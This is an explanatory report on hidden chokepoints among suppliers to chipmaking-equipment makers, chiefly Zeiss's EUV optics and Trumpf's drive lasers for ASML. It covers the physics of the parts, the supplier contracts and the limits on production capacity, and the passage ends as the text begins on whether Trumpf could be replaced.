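# Hidden Chokepoints among the Suppliers to Chipmaking Equipment Makers

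## What is inside a chipmaking tool, and who supplies it?

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer, into a grid of finished circuits. Five firms dominate the trade: ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These toolmakers design, assemble and maintain the machines. Other companies make many of the parts inside, such as mirrors, lasers, pumps, valves, power supplies and ceramic plates, and some of those companies have no competitor for the part they make. If one of them stopped delivering, the toolmaker could not finish its machines, and the chipmakers waiting for those machines could not expand. Governments care about these suppliers because a missing part could halt their own supply of chips, and withholding a part could hold back a rival's.

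In DQI's *Who really controls chip supply?*, Elena Barbarini of the market-research firm Yole Group puts worldwide investment in chipmaking equipment at around $130 billion in 2025, with China spending the most despite American export controls.

### Three steps, repeated

A chip consists of layers, sometimes dozens, and a factory (a "fab") builds each one with much the same sequence of steps. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) gives the standard outline of these steps, three of which matter most here.

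The first step is deposition, in which a tool lays a thin film of material for the new layer across the whole wafer. The film may be a metal to carry current, an insulator to block it, or a semiconductor. In many deposition tools, gases react in a sealed chamber, often with the help of a plasma, which is a gas so energised that its atoms have split into charged particles. Even whole tools have few suppliers. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives Applied Materials and Lam Research a combined 91% of the market for plasma deposition tools, based on data from about 2021.

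Lithography then draws the circuit pattern. First, another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. The lithography tool shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects light off it, and shrinks the image onto the wafer. It exposes one small area at a time, shifting the wafer between exposures. Baking and developing the resist leaves a stencil on top of the film.

Etching carves the pattern into the film. Reactive gases eat away the material that the resist leaves bare. The fab then strips off the resist, flattens the surface and starts on the next layer. The finest work needs "dry" etching, which uses plasma instead of liquid. The makers of dry etching tools buy the power supplies that drive the plasma, and many of the parts that carry the gas, from other companies. The fab also implants ions in some layers to adjust their electrical properties, and uses inspection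 tools (KLA's speciality) to check the wafer along the way. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*.

### DUV and EUV

How small a pattern can lithography print? Engineers use a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

$$\mathrm{CD} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. To print smaller features, a toolmaker can use a shorter wavelength, build bigger optics, or reduce k₁.

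Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at 248 or 193 nanometres and focus it with lenses. Immersion DUV machines hold a thin film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres, a fourteenth of the 193-nanometre wavelength. But the standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, so at equal k₁ it prints features about three and a half times finer than immersion DUV. The newer High-NA version has an NA of 0.55, which cuts the feature size by a further 40%.

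Chipmakers can make finer features than a single DUV exposure allows by printing one layer in several passes, but this requires more masks and more steps, and creates more chances for error. EUV often prints the same layer in one pass. DUV still prints most of the layers in a chip, and a fab will use both kinds of machine on the same wafer.

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but in DUV it competes with Nikon, a Japanese company. Lin puts Nikon's market share at 43% for dry 193-nanometre scanners and 9% for immersion ones, again using figures from about 2021.

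### One machine, taken apart

An EUV machine is the best example to examine because nearly every part of it follows from the fact that almost all materials, including glass and air, absorb EUV light. The machine therefore needs mirrors instead of lenses, and the light must travel through a vacuum. No lamp or laser produces EUV light directly.

In the light source, a powerful laser hits tiny droplets of tin as they fly through a near vacuum, turning each one into a ball of plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The latest commercial sources do this 60,000 times a second. ASML builds the source itself in San Diego through Cymer, which it bought in 2013. The laser comes from Trumpf, a German firm, according to PolicyRisk's company profile *ASML Holding*.

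The optics collect that light, shape it, bounce it off the mask and shrink the image onto the wafer. The German firm Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which have more than 100 layers of precisely engineered material.

One stage carries the mask and the other carries the wafer. They must move in step while the light is on, because a small misalignment between one layer and the next can ruin a chip. They must also be fast. ASML's NXE:3800E handles 220 wafers an hour, or about one every 16 seconds, including loading.

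The vacuum system of pumps, chambers and seals keeps air out of the light's path. Cleanliness matters as much as low pressure, because material that settles on a mirror makes it reflect less light.

A control system coordinates the tool's other parts. ASML says its lithography systems contain more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, and it develops the software that runs them. Without that software, the hardware could not print the chip's fine patterns.

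Each of these modules has its own suppliers, which the industry sorts into tiers by their distance from the toolmaker. Trumpf sells to ASML, so it is a tier-1 supplier. A firm that sells Trumpf a window or an amplifier part for the laser is in tier 2, and a firm that sells that supplier its crystal or powder is in tier 3.

Tin illustrates how many tiers of suppliers can lie behind a chipmaking tool. A fab depends on its EUV machine, the machine on its light source, and the source on a steady stream of very small tin droplets. The tin comes from a smelter, which gets its ore from a mine. ASML (2025) says in its annual report that several tiers of suppliers separate it from any smelter, and even more separate it from the mine. A smelter is therefore in tier 3 or 4 at the nearest. ASML has to ask its suppliers about tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold because the sale of these metals can finance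 armed conflict. For 2024, it asked 317 suppliers and got no valid answer from 84 of them. It compiled a list of 341 smelters from the other suppliers' answers.

### ASML's suppliers in numbers

ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, down from 5,150 the year before. Only about 900 of them sell parts and modules for ASML's products, and the other 4,200 sell the company everything else it needs. People often misread the total, as PolicyRisk does when it says each EUV machine contains parts from more than 5,000 suppliers.

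ASML spent €16.2 billion with suppliers in 2025, and 72% of that went toward its products. It labels 272 of its 900 product suppliers "business-critical", and these received 89% of the product spending, or about €10.4 billion, an average of €38 million each.

A supplier gets this label if it delivers a unique part, is the only one ASML uses, would take ASML more than 12 weeks to replace, or makes parts that take a long time to produce. Some of these suppliers may be replaceable, so 272 is better read as an upper limit on the number of irreplaceable firms that sell parts directly to ASML. The figure excludes suppliers in tier 2 and below.

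If the shares follow the order in which ASML lists the regions, 34% of the spending went to the Netherlands, 47% to the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 12% to North America and 7% to Asia. The suppliers are spread much more evenly, with between 700 and 1,600 in each region. Most of the money therefore goes to a fairly small group of firms close to ASML's home. These shares cover only direct suppliers, and a module that ASML buys from a Dutch firm may contain many Japanese or American parts.

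ASML is also turning to cheaper locations, mainly in Asia, for its mature products, while its newest technology stays near its headquarters in Veldhoven. ioplus' *ASML supply chain shifts towards Asia* reports that suppliers are moving production to Malaysia and Singapore because they expect ASML to assemble some dry DUV machines in the region. One of them, Hittech, has already started to shift parts from the Netherlands to Malaysia.

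### Why toolmakers buy in modules

Outside suppliers provide about 80% of ASML's bill of materials, the list of everything that goes into a machine. ASML has good reasons for relying on them, though it may seem risky for a company that depends on secrets and precision.

One reason toolmakers buy modules rather than make them is low volume. ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds in 2025, so even a factory that made one module for every system would produce only about ten a week, and most modules fit just one family of machines. Few factories can survive on that output. A specialist in lasers or vacuum pumps can spread the cost of its research and equipment across other customers and industries, but a toolmaker making the part only for itself could not. Low volume also discourages a second supplier, because if two firms split a run of a few hundred parts, neither may earn back what it spent on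 learning to make them.

Toolmakers also rely on suppliers for their skill. Polishing a mirror, firing a ceramic and stabilising a laser are separate crafts, and firms take decades to get good at any of them. ASML calls itself an architect and integrator. It decides what each module must do and how the modules fit together, and it leaves much of the manufacturing to specialists.

Buying from outside suppliers also reduces a toolmaker's risk. Chip equipment is a cyclical business, and a toolmaker that owned all its suppliers' factories would have to support them through every slump. ASML speaks of shared risks and incentives, but it seems doubtful that the sharing is equal. Raaijmakers (2025), in *ASML’s Herman Boom urges suppliers to invest more in knowledge and engineering*, describes a conference near Eindhoven of suppliers who had expected 25% growth that year but saw a double-digit decline,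 while ASML pressed them hard on cost. ASML's own sales rose by 15.6% in the same year.

Toolmakers sometimes bring a part in-house when they judge that relying on a supplier is too dangerous or that the supplier's progress is too slow, as ASML did with Cymer. Barbarini expects more of this, along with equity stakes and long-term contracts for suppliers' capacity.

### When a supplier is a chokepoint

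A part has a sole source when only one firm in the world can make it, and a single source when others could make it but the buyer uses only one. Before a fab accepts a part from a new supplier, it wants proof that the machine will run as well, as long and as cleanly as before. DQI puts this testing, known as qualification, at 6 to 18 months, and until it is over, a single source is as hard to do without as a sole source.

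Neither kind is automatically a chokepoint. The term's meaning has shifted. Khan and colleagues used it for items that advanced chipmaking needs, that only the United States and its allies produce, and that China cannot make well. That definition suits designing export controls, but it covers whole countries and classes of product. For a single part, it is more useful to define a chokepoint narrowly, as a supplier or small group of suppliers whose loss stops production and whom nobody can replace in time. Four questions determine whether a supplier fits this definition.

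1. How few suppliers are there? Count firms, not countries, and ask whether the firms themselves depend on the same supplier further down.
2. Does the tool work without the part? Some parts only make a machine faster or cheaper to run.
3. How long does replacement take? This includes developing the part, building the capacity and passing qualification.
4. How long do stocks last? If a buyer holds two years of stock and a substitute takes one year, there is no chokepoint.

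The last two matter only for the gap between them. The answer also depends on whether the part is built into the machine or wears out and has to be replaced. If a supplier of built-in parts fails, the toolmaker stops shipping new machines, but those already in fabs keep running. If a supplier of parts that wear out fails, the fabs are in trouble as soon as their spares run out.

The mirrors in an EUV machine meet all four criteria. Only Zeiss makes them, and the machine cannot form an image without them because no lens can focus EUV light. No alternative exists today, and a new one would still need the 6 to 18 months of qualification. The evidence on stocks is indirect. Longform.social, a secondary source, reports that ASML has been lending Carl Zeiss money to expand its capacity, which suggests that ASML has no spare optics in stock.

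Japan holds 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the equipment that moves wafers around during production. Chipmakers need them, but Lin points out that the technology is relatively simple and that firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China already make it, and probably could make more. Unless stocks were very thin, a sudden loss of the Japanese supply would not create a chokepoint, though it would cause delays and higher costs for some months while buyers tested the alternatives and the other makers expanded.

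## Why does ASML have only one supplier of optics?

ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one company, Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of Zeiss. The main reason is that nobody else makes mirrors good enough for a production EUV machine. ASML has also put so much money into Zeiss's factories that a second supplier would start far behind.

### From blank to mirror

An EUV mirror starts as a blank, a thick block of glass or glass-ceramic that must expand very little as it warms. Some warming is unavoidable because every mirror absorbs roughly a third of the light that reaches it. If one patch of a fused-silica block 5 centimetres thick became a tenth of a degree warmer than the rest, it would swell by about 2.5 nanometres, more than ten times the error the optics can tolerate. Zerodur, a glass-ceramic, has almost no thermal expansion at room temperature, according to a Zeiss brochure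 on mirrors for synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped accelerators that physicists use to make X-rays.

The two best-known makers of such materials are Schott in Germany, which makes Zerodur, and Corning in the United States, which makes a titanium-doped silica glass called ULE. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns both Schott and Zeiss.

Zeiss grinds the blank close to its final shape and then polishes it. The mirrors that form the image are aspheres, whose curvature varies across the surface, so a tool that fits one spot does not fit the next. Small computer-guided tools therefore work on one patch at a time. Kürz (2000), in slides from the early years of Zeiss's EUV programme, also lists magnetorheological finishing, in which a magnet stiffens a polishing fluid where it touches the glass. Ion-beam figuring makes the finest corrections. In a vacuum chamber, a narrow beam of ions knocks atoms off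 the surface, and the machine holds the beam longer over spots that are too high.

Between these passes, Zeiss measures the mirror with an interferometer, which compares light reflected from the mirror with light from a reference surface and uses the difference to map the height of the mirror's surface. Zeiss repeats the polishing and measuring until the surface meets the specification. It can correct only the errors it can measure, so the interferometer's accuracy limits the mirror's quality. In 2000, repeated readings from Kürz's instrument agreed to within 0.061 nanometres, but he estimated its accuracy at only 0.15 nanometres.

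Errors in a mirror's surface have different effects depending on their width. Those wider than about a millimetre distort the image. Ripples between a millimetre and a micrometre across scatter light within the image and reduce its contrast. Finer roughness scatters light out of the beam, so the mirror reflects less. In slides from 2004, Kürz gave a target of 0.25 nanometres for each of the three kinds of error and said the challenge was to meet all three targets at once. A small tool that corrects the overall shape can easily leave ripples.

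The polished surface still reflects almost no EUV light, so Zeiss coats it with about 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nanometres thick. Every boundary between the two materials reflects a little light, and because each pair is about half a wavelength thick, the reflections reinforce each other. The thickness has to be right across the whole mirror and match on every mirror in the machine. If one mirror's layers are 1% too thick, it reflects best at a wavelength 1% too long and loses light that the other mirrors reflect.

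Coatings have hardly improved since 2003, when Kürz already reported a reflectivity of 69.5% at a wavelength of 13.0 nanometres for coatings made with a process that Zeiss developed with the Dutch research institute FOM Rijnhuizen. The limit is still about 70%, because the molybdenum and silicon in the coatings absorb some of the light.

The Swiss engineering group Bühler makes coating machines under the name Leybold Optics, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Optics in Jena is a long-standing customer. Zeiss does not name the makers of its coating machines or mirror blanks in its slides on mirror production.

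### Eleven reflections

*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography? (2024)* counts four mirrors in the illuminator, which shapes the beam, and six in the projection optics, which shrink the image onto the wafer. The mask between them is a mirror too, so the light reflects eleven times. The share that survives is the reflectivity multiplied by itself eleven times:

$$0.70^{11} \approx 0.020 \qquad\qquad 0.65^{11} \approx 0.0088$$

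If 70% of the light survives each reflection, about 2% reaches the wafer, compared with less than 0.9% at 65%. A coating that is five percentage points worse therefore more than halves the light at the wafer and more than doubles the exposure time. The machine's output falls by somewhat less, because loading and positioning the wafer take as long as before. Actual light losses are larger than these figures because the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma, loses some of it first.

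Roughness eats into the same small remainder. The Zeiss synchrotron brochure gives a formula for the share of light a rough surface scatters, which for light arriving head-on becomes

$$S = 1 - e^{-(4\pi\sigma/\lambda)^2}$$

where σ is the roughness, measured as a root-mean-square average, and λ is the wavelength. With a roughness of 0.25 nanometres, Kürz's target in 2004, a mirror scatters about 5% of EUV light, and six of them together lose 28%. At 0.1 nanometres the six lose only 5%. The formula describes a single surface, so for a stack of layers it is an approximation, but it explains why Zeiss kept polishing after it had met its early targets.

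### How smooth is smooth enough?

Opticians have a rule of thumb called the Maréchal criterion. It treats an optical system as nearly perfect if the brightest point of a focused spot keeps at least 80% of the brightness that flawless optics would give. For small errors, the brightness ratio depends on the wavefront error σ, which is how far the light waves are out of step on (root-mean-square) average:

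$$1 - \left(\frac{2\pi\sigma}{\lambda}\right)^2 \geq 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma \leq \frac{\lambda}{14}$$

For EUV light at 13.5 nanometres, the whole system may therefore be out by 0.96 nanometres. Six projection mirrors have to share that allowance. If their errors are unrelated, the squares of the errors add up, so each mirror may contribute 0.96/√6, or 0.39 nanometres. A bump on a mirror also counts twice, because it shortens the light's path on the way in and again on the way out. Each surface may therefore be wrong by only half as much:

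$$\sigma_{\text{surface}} \leq \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot\frac{13.5\ \text{nm}}{14} \approx 0.2\ \text{nm}$$

That is about the width of a silicon atom.

A chipmaker needs more than the 80% that is acceptable for a telescope, because printing billions of identical transistors leaves less room for blur. *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) gives a requirement of less than 30 picometres (0.03 nanometres) for the surfaces of High-NA mirrors, about a seventh of the Maréchal figure. It reports roughness of 42 to 61 picometres on one such mirror after polishing, measured at sample points rather than across the whole surface, and describes this as close to the final targets.

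If an EUV mirror were the size of Germany, its largest error would be 0.1 millimetres high, according to *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022). On the same scale, a space telescope mirror would have bumps of 2 centimetres and a bathroom mirror bumps of 5 metres.

### What High-NA adds

The wider cone of light in a High-NA machine needs wider mirrors. It would also make light hit the mask at steep angles, so the raised parts of the pattern would cast shadows. Zeiss's designers keep the angles small by shrinking the image by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other, so the mask carries a stretched version of the pattern.

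The resulting optics are very large and heavy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. The projection optics contain more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, some seven times as much as the standard version. The illuminator adds 25,000 parts and 6 tons. A single mirror weighs several hundred kilograms, ten times as much as a standard EUV mirror, and is about twice the size. Zeiss spends months machining it. To check the mirror's shape, Zeiss built a vacuum chamber that measures 5 metres by 10, has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons.

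These mirrors have now left the development stage. In July 2026 Intel began high-volume production of some of its processors with High-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). High-NA orders now compete with standard EUV orders for Zeiss's skilled staff and for any equipment used to make both kinds of optics.

### Lenses for DUV

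DUV optics are easier to make than EUV optics, but still difficult. Most glass absorbs 193-nanometre light or darkens under it, so lens makers rely on two materials, synthetic fused silica for most elements and calcium fluoride crystal for some others. Calcium fluoride spreads wavelengths differently from silica, so a designer can use one to cancel the other's colour errors. It also withstands intense laser pulses that slowly compact silica and change its shape.

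Each surface of a 193-nanometre lens can be about 50 times less accurate than an EUV mirror and still meet the criterion behind the 0.2-nanometre figure. The wavelength is 14 times longer, and a bump on a silica lens changes the light's path by only 0.56 times the bump's height, against twice the height for a mirror. A lens column has many more surfaces than six, which uses up part of that margin, but the difference helps to explain why three companies still make DUV scanners and only one makes EUV scanners.

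### What "only supplier" means

Nikon and Canon, ASML's two competitors in DUV, design and build their own projection lenses. Nikon makes them for 193-nanometre machines, both dry and immersion, while Canon's current scanners use wavelengths no shorter than 248 nanometres. Zeiss is therefore ASML's only supplier of lithography lenses, though other companies make them. A Nikon lens does a similar job, but to use one, ASML would have to redesign its machine around it and persuade a direct rival to sell it.

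Other firms make EUV mirrors, but not for production machines. Thales' *EUV Imaging Mirrors* (2026) advertises silica mirrors with shape errors below 0.5 nanometres. The German firm optiXfab measured a reflectivity of 66.5% on one of them and said this was within 1% of its own test samples. That is excellent for a microscope, which is what Thales built the mirrors for. In a scanner, the 1% difference would lose about 15% of the light after eleven reflections. Six mirrors with errors of 0.5 nanometres would keep only about 27% of the ideal brightness, far below the Maréchal limit of 80%. The Thales mirrors are also nearly spherical, which makes them easier to polish.

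The American company Zygo has worked on EUV optics with an NA of 0.5 for small research tools with two projection mirrors, according to a paper by Soufli, Spiller and colleagues from the company. A scanner has to print a much larger field at a time. Kürz's slides from 2003 give a field of 0.2 by 0.6 millimetres for a small research tool and 26 by 2 millimetres for the six-mirror production design, over 400 times the area.

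Zeiss is therefore a sole source for EUV optics and closer to a single source for DUV optics, though in the short run ASML could not replace either Zeiss's EUV mirrors or its DUV lenses.

### "Two companies, one business"

ASML and Zeiss SMT have worked under framework agreements since 1997, and ASML describes the alliance as "two companies, one business". Each is the other's only partner for optical columns, the complete assemblies of lenses or mirrors that go into a scanner. So a newcomer that could build everything else in an EUV machine could not buy the optics from Zeiss.

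In November 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion in cash for 24.9% of Zeiss SMT's parent company. The price valued the whole company at about €4 billion, less than the €5.06 billion in sales that Zeiss's semiconductor segment made in the year to September 2025. Carl Zeiss AG, which belongs entirely to the Carl Zeiss Foundation, controls the company. ASML states in its accounts that it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect the company's results, even though nearly all of those activities concern ASML.

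ASML and Zeiss SMT made their current agreement in 2021 and revised it in May 2025. Both must approve certain investments and the specifications of what Zeiss SMT supplies. Prices vary with how well each company does in lithography that year. If Zeiss SMT's cash flow threatens to fall below an agreed floor, ASML may have to pay in advance for future deliveries. If Zeiss SMT has to invest more than a set amount to keep up with ASML's plans, ASML lends it the money. Under the 2025 revision, these loans carry no interest, and Zeiss SMT repays them over 7 or 15 years in instalments that rise and fall with its revenue.

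At the end of 2025, Zeiss owed ASML €1.9 billion in loans and had received another €1.2 billion in advance payments. ASML also helps pay for High-NA research, though this support fell from €67.6 million in 2023 to €22.5 million in 2025 as the product matured. Over the same period, ASML's purchases from Zeiss SMT rose from €3.3 billion to €4.4 billion, more than a hundred times what it spent with its average business-critical supplier.

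A second optics maker would need time and comparable factories, which it would have to finance before it delivered a single usable mirror. Zeiss's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025) traces the company's EUV work to a workshop in 1995, and ASML did not ship its first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing until 2018. The newcomer would then share orders for a few hundred projection mirrors a year. ASML's usual policy is "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying a part from one firm while making sure that another could make it. But ASML concedes that EUV parts are often so complex and specialised that using several suppliers makes no economic sense.

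ASML says in the risk section of its 2025 annual report that Zeiss SMT's capacity limits the number of lithography systems ASML can build. If Zeiss SMT ended the relationship, or could not make optics for a prolonged period, ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Companies list even unlikely risks in such sections, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but few say that losing one supplier would shut them down.

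A deliberate break seems unlikely, because Zeiss needs ASML almost as much as ASML needs Zeiss. ASML's purchases in 2025 equalled about 87% of the yearly sales of Zeiss's semiconductor segment, allowing for a three-month difference in their accounting years. The segment brought in 42% of the €11.9 billion in group revenue reported in Zeiss's *Annual Report 2024/25*. In June 2026, the company described itself as strongly dependent on its semiconductor business (Zeiss, 2026). A fire, a cyberattack or a long power cut is a more realistic worry.

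### Two sites and a full order book

Zeiss SMT can make optical columns at only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, both in Germany, and the two can't fully replace each other. According to the company's slides, its halls for making, coating, measuring and assembling High-NA optics are at Oberkochen, so a disaster there could stop High-NA production even if Wetzlar kept running.

Zeiss is expanding both sites. Zeiss (2026) announced in July that it is adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work at Oberkochen. It broke ground there in May 2022, and the first building, which contains offices, opened four years later. The others will open in stages. Work on a new factory at Wetzlar began in spring 2023. Zeiss (2024) celebrated the completion of the building's shell in June 2024, and construction was still under way two years later.

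Demand is growing faster than the buildings. ASML (2026) said in its results for the second quarter that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. It gave the same percentages for immersion DUV. The plans translate into roughly these numbers:

| | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV machines | 65 | 85 | 110 |
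| Projection mirrors they need | 390 | 510 | 660 |
| Immersion DUV machines | 130 | 170 | 220 |

By its own count, Zeiss had delivered more than 140 sets of standard EUV optics by September 2021 and more than 180 by June 2022, or roughly 55 to 60 a year. The plan for 2028 calls for almost twice that rate, not counting High-NA machines.

Tom's Hardware reports that ASML is cutting the time it takes to build a scanner from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, which would let it build about 40% more machines in the same halls. But faster assembly in Veldhoven only helps if the optics arrive on time, and the mirrors still take months to make in Oberkochen.

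Zeiss rejects the idea that it will hold ASML back. In August 2026 Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss SMT, told Bloomberg that he was confident of meeting demand (Nieuws.nl, *Zeiss kan vraag aan*, 2026). He pointed to the new space at Oberkochen and extra capacity at another site, and said Zeiss could expand further if necessary (van Gerven, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, 2026). Van Gerven adds that Zeiss has been the bottleneck at least twice before, when chipmakers adopted EUV for mass production in the 2010s and during the chip boom of the pandemic.

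Rohmund's confidence deserves some weight, since he knows his order book and had been building for four years. But he spoke before October, when ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028, as Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports. Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Fouquet did not name optics as the constraint, which may lie elsewhere in the supply chain or in ASML's own factories. If the constraint is Zeiss, money alone will not remove it quickly. ASML has been lending Zeiss SMT money to expand since 2021, and much of the new space at Oberkochen has yet to open.

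## Who makes the light for lithography machines?

The light that Zeiss's mirrors and lenses shape comes from other suppliers' equipment. In an EUV machine, it comes from a tin-plasma source that ASML builds through Cymer, around a laser that only Trumpf supplies. DUV machines use a different kind of laser, which the whole industry buys from two firms, Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton.

### From tin droplet to light

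The EUV source repeats its cycle 50,000 times a second, or 60,000 in the newest machines. Each cycle starts in the droplet generator, whose components ASML provides, according to TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*. Pressure forces molten tin through a small nozzle, and a vibrating crystal breaks the jet into droplets 20 to 30 micrometres wide. *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025) gives their speed as 80 to 100 metres a second, so at 50,000 droplets a second they are at most 2 millimetres apart.

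A weak laser pulse, the pre-pulse, hits the tin droplet and flattens it into a disc, which absorbs the next pulse better than a sphere would. Some laboratories use a separate laser for this step, but TRUMPF's system fires both pulses. The much stronger main pulse then turns the disc into a plasma at around 220,000°C. At that temperature the tin atoms lose many of their electrons, and the resulting ions radiate strongly at wavelengths close to 13.5 nanometres.

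The plasma shines in all directions. The collector, a curved 45-kilogram Zeiss mirror 66 centimetres across, gathers part of the light and focuses it on the opening where it enters the scanner.

The collector sits right next to the exploding tin droplets. Droplets of this size add up to between 130 and 430 grams of tin a day. A film of tin one nanometre thick across the whole collector would absorb roughly a tenth of the light, and the droplets deliver enough tin to make one, about 2.5 milligrams, in about a second. ASML therefore keeps low-pressure hydrogen flowing through the chamber. The hydrogen slows the fast ions before they can damage the mirror's coating, and it reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas that the pumps remove. Hydrogen suits this job because it absorbs little EUV light.

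The protection works well, but the collector still loses reflectivity. Mizoguchi reports that in 2015 it lost 0.6% with every billion pulses, and that by 2020 ASML had cut the loss to 0.1%. At 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take five and a half hours, so a collector that once lost a tenth of its reflectivity in four days of continuous firing now takes more than three weeks to lose that much. Replacing one used to stop the machine for 50 hours and now takes about seven, but the collector still accounts for nearly 70% of the source's maintenance costs.

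Chipmakers therefore depend on Zeiss even for EUV machines that are already running. Projection mirrors stay in the machine for years, but collectors need regular replacement. If Zeiss stopped delivering new collectors, the machines would slow down as the old ones reflected less light.

### Inside Trumpf's laser

The drive laser, which fires both pulses, uses carbon dioxide and produces infrared light at a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine*, from the newsletter Frontier | Winston (2026), describes it as a chain of lasers and amplifiers. Two small seed lasers produce pulses with an average power of a few watts. A preamplifier raises this to about 100 watts, and four large amplifiers then raise it to 40 kilowatts, with peaks of several megawatts during each pulse.

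Each amplifier is a tube of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. Radio-frequency power excites the gas, which passes its energy to the light travelling through it. A pump drives the gas around a loop at high speed to carry away the heat. Trumpf's EUV amplifiers build partly on existing technology. Mizoguchi describes the large ones as four 10-kilowatt welding lasers on a common frame.

The beam enters and leaves the amplifiers through windows that keep the gas in. Carbon dioxide lasers usually have zinc selenide windows, but at this power the material heats up and distorts the beam. Trumpf uses synthetic diamond, which absorbs very little of the light and conducts heat extremely well. The American company II-VI, now called Coherent, supplies the windows and expanded its production for Trumpf in 2018. It grows the diamond from gas in reactors it designs itself. II-VI also listed zinc selenide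 parts for the same laser systems. Coherent is thus a tier-2 supplier to ASML. It may not be the only source of the diamond windows, because Element Six, another maker of synthetic diamond, has also developed large windows for EUV drive lasers.

Reflected light was the hardest problem. Some of the beam bounces off the plasma back into the amplifiers, which amplify it just as they do the original pulse. This uses up energy meant for the next shot. In 2013, Trumpf applied for a patent on a way to block the reflections, and the resulting module roughly doubled the EUV light from each shot.

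Cymer asked Trumpf for such a laser in 2005, when nothing close to it existed. Peter Leibinger, who ran Trumpf's laser business, gave the project a 5% chance of commercial success and approved it anyway. By 2017 Trumpf had spent about €250 million on EUV. ASML later made Trumpf responsible for designing the whole drive laser, because it saw little sense in keeping a large team to connect Trumpf's modules. This left ASML with less of the knowledge it would need to bring in another supplier.

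### Where a megawatt goes

A source that delivers 500 watts of EUV light at 50,000 pulses a second produces this much per pulse:

$$\frac{500\ \text{W}}{50{,}000\ \text{s}^{-1}} = 0.010\ \text{J} = 10\ \text{mJ}$$

The drive laser puts in 40,000 watts, or 0.8 joules per droplet, which is 80 times as much. In *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026), two ratios largely determine a source's efficiency: how much of the electricity becomes laser light, and how much of the laser light becomes usable EUV. The second ratio is the conversion efficiency. It counts only light in a band 2% wide, centred on 13.5 nanometres, that leaves the plasma on the laser's side, where the collector is. *Controlling ion kinetic energy distributions in laser produced plasma sources* (2018) cites a value of 4.7%. With that figure and the 70% mirrors discussed earlier, the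 budget looks like this:

| | Average power | Energy per droplet |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the drive laser | about 1 MW | 20 J |
| Infrared light hitting the tin | 40 kW | 0.8 J |
| Usable EUV on the collector's side | 1.9 kW | 38 mJ |
| EUV entering the scanner | 500 W | 10 mJ |
| EUV at the wafer, after eleven reflections | 10 W | 0.2 mJ |

In a typical machine, only about a quarter of the usable EUV light from the plasma reaches the scanner, because the collector cannot surround the plasma completely and absorbs some of the light it catches. Roughly one part in 100,000 of the electrical energy the machine draws reaches the wafer as EUV light. With losses this large, a weaker laser is no substitute. Halving the laser's power would roughly halve the EUV light and double the exposure time.

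ASML's first prototype had a one-watt light source in 2010. In 2018 the company reached 250 watts, enough for chipmakers to start volume production. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, 2024) reports that the current NXE:3800E has a source of more than 500 watts.

ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025 by exploding 100,000 droplets a second. Each droplet still yields 10 millijoules, as in the example above, so all the extra power comes from the higher rate. The laser also fires at each droplet three times instead of twice, with two pulses to shape it and one to heat it, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. ASML wants the new source in fabs by 2030, when it expects a machine to handle 330 wafers an hour.

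Electricity may become the tighter limit. Mizoguchi argues that reaching 1,000 watts the usual way would require a drive laser of about 100 kilowatts, but today's laser already draws more than a megawatt and restricts where a chipmaker can build a fab. ASML says the higher droplet rate also made the system more efficient, which should ease the problem. Trumpf's next laser, which went into series production in 2026, also uses less energy. It weighs over 20 tons, about twice as much as its predecessor, according to TRUMPF (2025).

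### Could another firm replace Trumpf?

Trumpf is the only company that supplies EUV drive lasers, and an EUV machine cannot make light without one. Trumpf therefore meets two of the four tests for a chokepoint. How long it would take to replace Trumpf is harder to judge, because a rival laser once existed.

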